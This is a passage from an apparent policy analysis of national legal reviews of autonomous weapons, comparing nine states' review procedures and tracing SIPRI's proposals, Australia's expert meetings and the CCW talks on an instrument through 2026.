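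SIPRI largely agrees with them. Boulanin does not want guidelines to discourage states with little money or expertise from setting up reviews, and says that no one model fits all. The objection therefore barely weakens his proposals, but it is a more serious problem for people who want states to draft an international standard process for Article 36 reviews. They hope that with a standard, lessons from one deployment of an autonomous weapon would be applied to the next, and it would be clearer who is accountable for what the weapon does.

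The two sides may disagree less than they appear to, because a standard can cover different things. McClelland's point is persuasive against standardizing who sits on the committee and when it meets, but much weaker against a common minimum for evidence. States could agree, for example, that every review of a weapon with automatic target recognition must record how often the weapon misses lawful targets, how often it selects civilian objects, and in what conditions the testers measured both. A large defence ministry and a single official could both follow that rule. Poorer states might still struggle to pay for the measurements, so such a minimum would work best with pooled tests.

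Another difficulty is the constant and rapid development of technology. Boulanin calls it "a major hindrance" to universal standards for testing and says that testers must keep revising their methods. A detailed protocol negotiated over five years could be out of date by the time states signed it. This is a good argument against fixing test methods in a treaty, but it strengthens the case for regular exchange, since states whose methods keep changing have more to tell each other. A rule about what to record would also last longer than a rule about how to test.

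### What national reviews cannot settle

The campaign group Article 36 called the sharing of review procedures "welcome and necessary", but made the more basic objection that national reviews were an insufficient response to autonomous weapons. International law contained no clear rule on how much human control a weapon needs, and reviewers can apply only the rules that exist. Two states could adopt the same procedure, run the same tests on the loitering munition and still disagree about whether an operator who only launches it has enough control.

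The group also argued that only the states thinking of acquiring autonomous weapons would review them, although the consequences would reach everyone else. Those states would have no duty to consult others, and a list of best practices would not bind them. Some states consider human rights law and some do not, so their conclusions could differ even if their methods were the same. Reviewers also assess weapons one at a time, while the group was worried about a general shift in who, or what, decides to use force. Each approval could become a precedent for the next, without anyone deciding on the shift as a whole. The group did not think small teams, mostly of lawyers, should in effect settle the future of warfare.

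Britain had told the CCW in 2015 that the Article 36 process was made for exactly this kind of situation. The group disagreed and wanted states to concentrate on a treaty prohibiting weapons that operate without meaningful human control over individual attacks. It argued that improving reviews first would take a long time and divert resources. The ICRC valued the reviews but said that states could not leave such fundamental questions "solely" to them.

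SIPRI's proposals do not depend on reviews being sufficient, and Boulanin spoke openly about the difficulties of testing when he launched his paper. Even if states agreed by treaty that every attack needs meaningful human control, somebody would still have to check whether a particular munition allows it. The campaign group Article 36 accepts this, and its *Evaluating ‘meaningful human control’ in weapon review processes* presents national reviews as one way to put such a treaty into effect.

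The remaining disagreement is mostly about priorities. The group is right that sharing review procedures cannot create a missing rule. Its argument that work on reviews is a diversion is less convincing now, because Blanchard and Goussac found in 2025 that more than a decade of international talks had made only limited progress. States that had spent those years improving their reviews would at least have better reviews.

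The group also proposed discussing reviews of all weapons, separately from the debate on autonomous weapons. With Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, it looked for lessons in how Britain and the European Union regulate pesticides, medicines, nuclear power and police weapons. The initial findings favoured several phases of analysis, an automatic new review when evidence of harm appears, publication of some results, and independent bodies to enforce compliance. Independent enforcement would go well beyond SIPRI's recommendations and, unlike them, would address the objection that a state can publish a good procedure and ignore it.

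### From exchange to procurement

SIPRI's recent work gives less prominence to exchanging review procedures. Blanchard and Goussac interviewed officials from every UN regional group about what to do next on autonomous weapons. They list legal reviews among the practical measures raised repeatedly since 2010, along with reliability tests and standards for developers. But none of their three recommendations is about reviews. They ask states to be open about the full range of policies they would consider, to build any new agreement on the draft text the CCW group has been developing, and to take account of the wider risks of using AI in decisions to use force.

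In their 2025 Lieber Institute article, Goussac of SIPRI and Liivoja announced a forthcoming *Good Practices in the Legal Review of Weapons*, which they had developed with four other specialists. This is close to what Boulanin hoped for in 2015, except that experts drew up the practices and states have not agreed on them.

SIPRI has concentrated on procurement, the process by which governments buy weapons. A SIPRI commentary explains that a state that has promised to develop and use military AI lawfully needs to conduct a legal review of any AI system it is thinking of buying. Goussac and Boulanin want states to publish their expectations for suppliers, adapt their procurement processes to their legal obligations and policy commitments, and put procurement on the agenda of international discussions. The published expectations could partly serve the purpose of the exchange that SIPRI proposed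 in 2015, because although a government would write them for companies, other governments could also read them and learn what evidence it requires before it buys.

The change of focus has also made SIPRI's researchers more wary of manufacturers. In 2015 Boulanin was willing to let them run the tests on agreed terms. Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, agree that developers should consider humanitarian law when they design military AI, but warn that states may come to rely too much on industry to make it lawful. Pooling could make this worse, because if five buyers used the same manufacturer's test data, a mistake in it would carry into all five reviews.

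## What states have disclosed and exchanged so far

SIPRI's main contribution to the exchange of review practice is the 2017 compendium by Boulanin and Verbruggen, which covers nine countries.

### Nine procedures compared

The table shows the procedures as the governments described them in 2017. "Not stated" means that a country's entry does not cover the point.

| State | Who reviews | Does the result bind? | Main evidence | Who may see the records |
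|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | A permanent commission of six defence ministry members, including a military doctor | No, though its advice usually prevails | The manufacturer's technical description, the commission's own tests, other states' test results | Officials who need to know; the files are not classified |
| Germany | A steering group of defence ministry departments under the legal directorate | Yes, unless overruled | Technical description, reliability, medical and environmental effects; further assessments on request | Depends on the case, under German law |
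| Netherlands | A working group investigates, a commission advises and the defence minister decides | Yes, on all the armed forces | The manufacturer's data, with at least a check against open sources; extra tests where possible; some foreign assessments | Government employees who need to know |
| New Zealand | The Director of Defence Legal Services | Yes | Open and classified information, published test results, independent tests where appropriate, other states' reviews | Officials; the public can request official information |
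| Norway | The Chief of Defence, with a permanent committee for difficult cases | The committee only advises, but its findings carry significant weight | Not stated | Not stated |
| Sweden | An independent delegation whose members the government chooses | No; the agency concerned can appeal to the government | The agency's documents and test results; the delegation can ask for more | The public can request unclassified documents |
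| Switzerland | The defence ministry's Law of Armed Conflict Section | A purchase requires confirmation that the weapon is lawful | The manufacturer's documents; Swiss tests if necessary | Not stated |
| United Kingdom | Military lawyers from the army, navy and air force at a defence ministry centre | Not stated | Documents from the manufacturer and the armed forces; independent tests if needed | Not stated |
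| United States | Authorised lawyers, under rules that each military department sets | A purchase must meet the legal requirements | No general list; data on human effects for non-lethal weapons | Classified; generally the office that wrote them, though Pentagon lawyers often share reviews |

A reviewing body's independence does not determine its power. Sweden's delegation stands outside the government but can only advise, while in New Zealand a legal director within the defence organisation makes a binding decision. Belgium's commission usually has to be unanimous, and if it is not, the Chief of Defence receives the competing opinions. Germany's steering group can bind the ministry on legal questions, but only a few cases, such as a weapon under an absolute ban, can be decided on the law alone. In most cases the group supplies criteria for a purchasing decision that also depends on politics,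 military need and money.

Formal rejections are also a poor measure of what reviews achieve. The Dutch procedure has no formal appeal, but officials warn the armed service early if a negative decision is coming, so that it can withdraw its request or propose a different weapon. A weapon withdrawn this way would not count as a rejection. This weakens the campaign group Article 36's point that it knew of no evidence of reviews stopping problematic weapons, since reviews could work well without producing such evidence. It doesn't show that they do work well, because outsiders can't see the withdrawn requests.

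The countries also disagree about whether a review should cover reliability. Germany's steering group normally receives a statement of how reliable a weapon is and what risks remain when troops use it as intended. Dutch reviewers do not usually consider reliability, because procurement officials already check it, chiefly to keep their own personnel safe. That division of labour makes sense for a rifle but would be risky for a loitering munition that chooses its own targets, since a recognition error could kill civilians without endangering any Dutch soldier. Dutch reviewers can consider reliability data if they receive it, and for such a weapon they would need to ask for it.

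At least four of the nine governments already use or supply evidence from abroad. Belgium may rely on other states' tests. New Zealand's reviewers must consider other states' use and reviews of the same weapon, and the United States can give a foreign buyer some information from its own review. The Netherlands never treats a manufacturer's assurance of legality as sufficient, but it may accept another government's assessment if that government will substantiate it or has proved trustworthy before. These exchanges take place case by case and involve more sensitive information than a description of a review committee. Boulanin's suggestion that states should start pooling tests within alliances therefore looks realistic.

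Even close partners do not treat a shared review as a substitute for their own. Lawyers in the US Army, Navy and Air Force often exchange reviews and ask each other to concur, but another department that wants to buy the same weapon still needs its own legal review. States with different treaty obligations have at least as much reason to require their own.

Belgium provides the compendium's best example of testing that led to a condition of use. Its Royal Military Academy fired non-lethal projectiles at stand-ins for the human body and modelled the impact numerically. Based on these studies, the commission recommended guidelines for users, notably on safe distances. The work was part of an international effort to standardise how states assess the risks of such weapons. A common test method is therefore feasible for at least one type of weapon, although the force of a blunt projectile is much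 easier to measure than how well recognition software performs.

The compendium relies on states' descriptions of themselves, and it has other limits as a source on actual practice. No entry gives the outcome of a review of a named weapon, and the only annual figure is Sweden's two or three reviews. Boulanin and Verbruggen do not print the questionnaire, so a reader cannot tell whether Norway left out its evidence requirements or was not asked about them. Seven of the nine states are European, and the other two are New Zealand and the United States. France, which took part in SIPRI's 2015 seminar, is missing, as is every state in Africa, Asia and Latin America. A small ministry could still learn something from Switzerland, where one legal section conducts the reviews and consults chemists, doctors or physicists when it needs them.

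The entries are also nine years old. The American entry, for instance, describes a 2012 Pentagon directive that required three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon replaced that directive in January 2023. A government looking for a model should use the compendium to see how reviews can be designed, and check the current rules with the country concerned.

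### Australia's expert meetings

Since 2023, governments have also compared their procedures in person. Australia held expert meetings on the legal review of autonomous weapons in Sydney in March 2023 and April 2024, and in Geneva in March 2025.

Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues (2024) report in *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the Australian Defence Force convened the second meeting, which lasted three days and was chaired by Colonel Damian Copeland. The governmental and non-governmental experts came from Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of these eight states were in SIPRI's compendium, so most of them had already described their procedures publicly.

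On the first day, government experts explained how their countries review weapons in general and autonomous or AI-enabled systems in particular. The participants then discussed what reviewers might need to change. Topics included the role of industry, the security of autonomous systems, the definition of key terms and how openly states should share information. Wolf and colleagues describe the exchange as a confidence-building measure, and SIPRI justified its compendium in the same way. They report no common standard. The participants also discussed "Elements of Good Practice", which the organisers dealt with separately and which probably contributed to the good-practice document that Goussac and Liivoja announced in 2025.

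Australia reported the results of the meetings to the CCW in a working paper. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, includes the paper in its collection *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. States that had not attended could therefore at least learn about the meetings.

The Geneva meeting followed on 10–11 March 2025, with the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security as Australia's partner. According to the public summary of *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), the aim was to improve reviews through "the voluntary sharing of national practices". Government experts again presented on the first day. Participants also considered what the ICRC, civil society and academics were doing to support national reviews. The summary mentions no agreement between the governments.

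It is unclear whether a fourth meeting took place in 2026. The UN's disarmament office lists none among the side events at that year's two CCW expert sessions (UNODA, 2026), but Australia could have held one elsewhere, as it did with an earlier meeting in Sydney.

SIPRI seems to have played a modest part in the series. Netta Goussac, now one of its researchers, co-wrote the report on the 2024 meeting, and SIPRI is among the affiliations listed for the 2025 report, with no indication of what its contributor did. Australia convened all three meetings, and nothing shows that SIPRI's proposals prompted them. Boulanin himself noted in 2015 that several states and civil society organisations had already called for more cooperation on reviews. SIPRI's own side event at the CCW in March 2026 was about buying military AI.

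Unlike the compendium, the meetings let officials question each other and return a year later with changes. But they mostly served states that already had something to present. Wolf and colleagues describe the participants as a community of "like-minded States". A government with no review procedure would have had little to contribute to the first day, though it might have gained the most from listening.

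### How many states conduct reviews?

Boulanin counted 12 to 15 states in 2015. The figure of "fewer than 20" in SIPRI's press release for the same paper is compatible with that count and may have allowed more room for undisclosed procedures. The most recent figure is about 20, from Buchan in 2026.

Disclosure alone could explain this apparent modest rise. Suppose 20 states were conducting reviews in 2015 but only 14 had told anyone. If the other six later described their procedures at a conference, the count would rise by six even if no additional weapons were reviewed. The researchers may also have used different definitions. Switzerland, for example, reviewed weapons before 2007 but not systematically, and researchers might disagree on whether to count that.

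The compendium could not have shown growth in any case, because all eight procedures for which Boulanin and Verbruggen give starting dates existed before Boulanin published his count. The dates range from 1974 in Sweden and the United States to March 2015 in Germany, and a ninth procedure is undated. To measure growth, researchers would need to record when each state began its reviews as well as when it first disclosed them.

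Either way, the number is very small. Even if all 20 states belonged to Additional Protocol I, they would make up only about 11 per cent of its parties. Membership is also a poor guide to practice. Ukraine's delegate said at the CCW in September 2026 that some states outside the protocol have effective procedures while some states inside it have none, according to an automatic transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Ten years of publications and meetings have made the existing procedures much better known, but there is no good evidence that they have made reviews common.

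### Legal reviews in the CCW talks

The CCW offers a way to reach states that neither answered SIPRI's questionnaire nor went to Sydney. Its group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) worked from 2024 to 2026 on elements for a possible international instrument. Under the draft in the group's *Rolling text* (2025), as it stood in December 2025, states "should" conduct legal reviews of these weapons and of modifications that significantly affect how a weapon finds and attacks targets or what effects it has. The draft also encouraged "the voluntary exchange of relevant practices between States", subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

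The word "should" drew objections because most states already have a duty to review weapons. Reaching Critical Will reported that a few participants in an early 2026 consultation wanted reviews, testing and training to be obligations. In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, reminded delegates that Article 36 already makes reviews compulsory and asked for the whole section to become the basis of legal rules.

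When the experts met again from 31 August to 4 September, the draft said that states "must" conduct reviews in accordance with their obligations under international law. The change is smaller than it seems, because a state with no such obligation could accept the sentence and do nothing. Shortly before the group finished its work, the delegate of Turkey, which is outside the protocol, said that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations, and that Turkey's agreement did not mean it accepted the wording as customary law, according to another United Nations transcript. Ukraine, by contrast, regarded weapon reviews as an emerging standard of international law and thought that the paragraph could help to develop it.

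Delegates also argued about which modifications should lead to another review. The draft now referred to "substantial" changes in a weapon's functioning, but Britain preferred "material", which it said was more familiar to legal reviewers. Some delegations wanted to drop the provision on modifications, but Ukraine objected that new weapons and changes to existing ones are different matters.

The dispute over testing may matter more in practice. Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute, Australia's partner at the Geneva meeting, warned against removing the word "variable" from a requirement to test weapons in operational environments. They argued that without it, testers could examine a weapon in a few settings that did not reflect its actual use. They also suggested that states keep operational logs so investigators could reconstruct what a weapon had done. In August, the ICRC's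 *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had likewise urged states to keep the provisions on testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". It did not mention the exchange of review practice.

Britain's delegate saw "particular value" in the review paragraph's encouragement of voluntary exchange, which could build international confidence in how states review autonomous weapons. Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the report should require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. The two positions are compatible, since the exchange of procedures that SIPRI recommended in 2015 does not involve sharing any of these.

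The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to their chair in a later United Nations transcript. The states then had to decide what to do with the report at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements. These included 66 of the CCW's 128 parties, but a majority was not enough because the CCW decides by consensus.

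The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and that states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains unsettled. They have until 2028 to do so, according to an Associated Press story (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). A Japanese news report adds that the expert group will recommend whether the instrument should be binding (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026).

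Whether a protocol is binding matters more for reviews than for exchange. A binding protocol could give states outside Additional Protocol I a duty to review autonomous weapons if its drafters removed the reference to each state's existing obligations. Exchange would stay voluntary even under a binding protocol if the wording only encouraged it, so states that want to compare procedures have no reason to wait until 2028.
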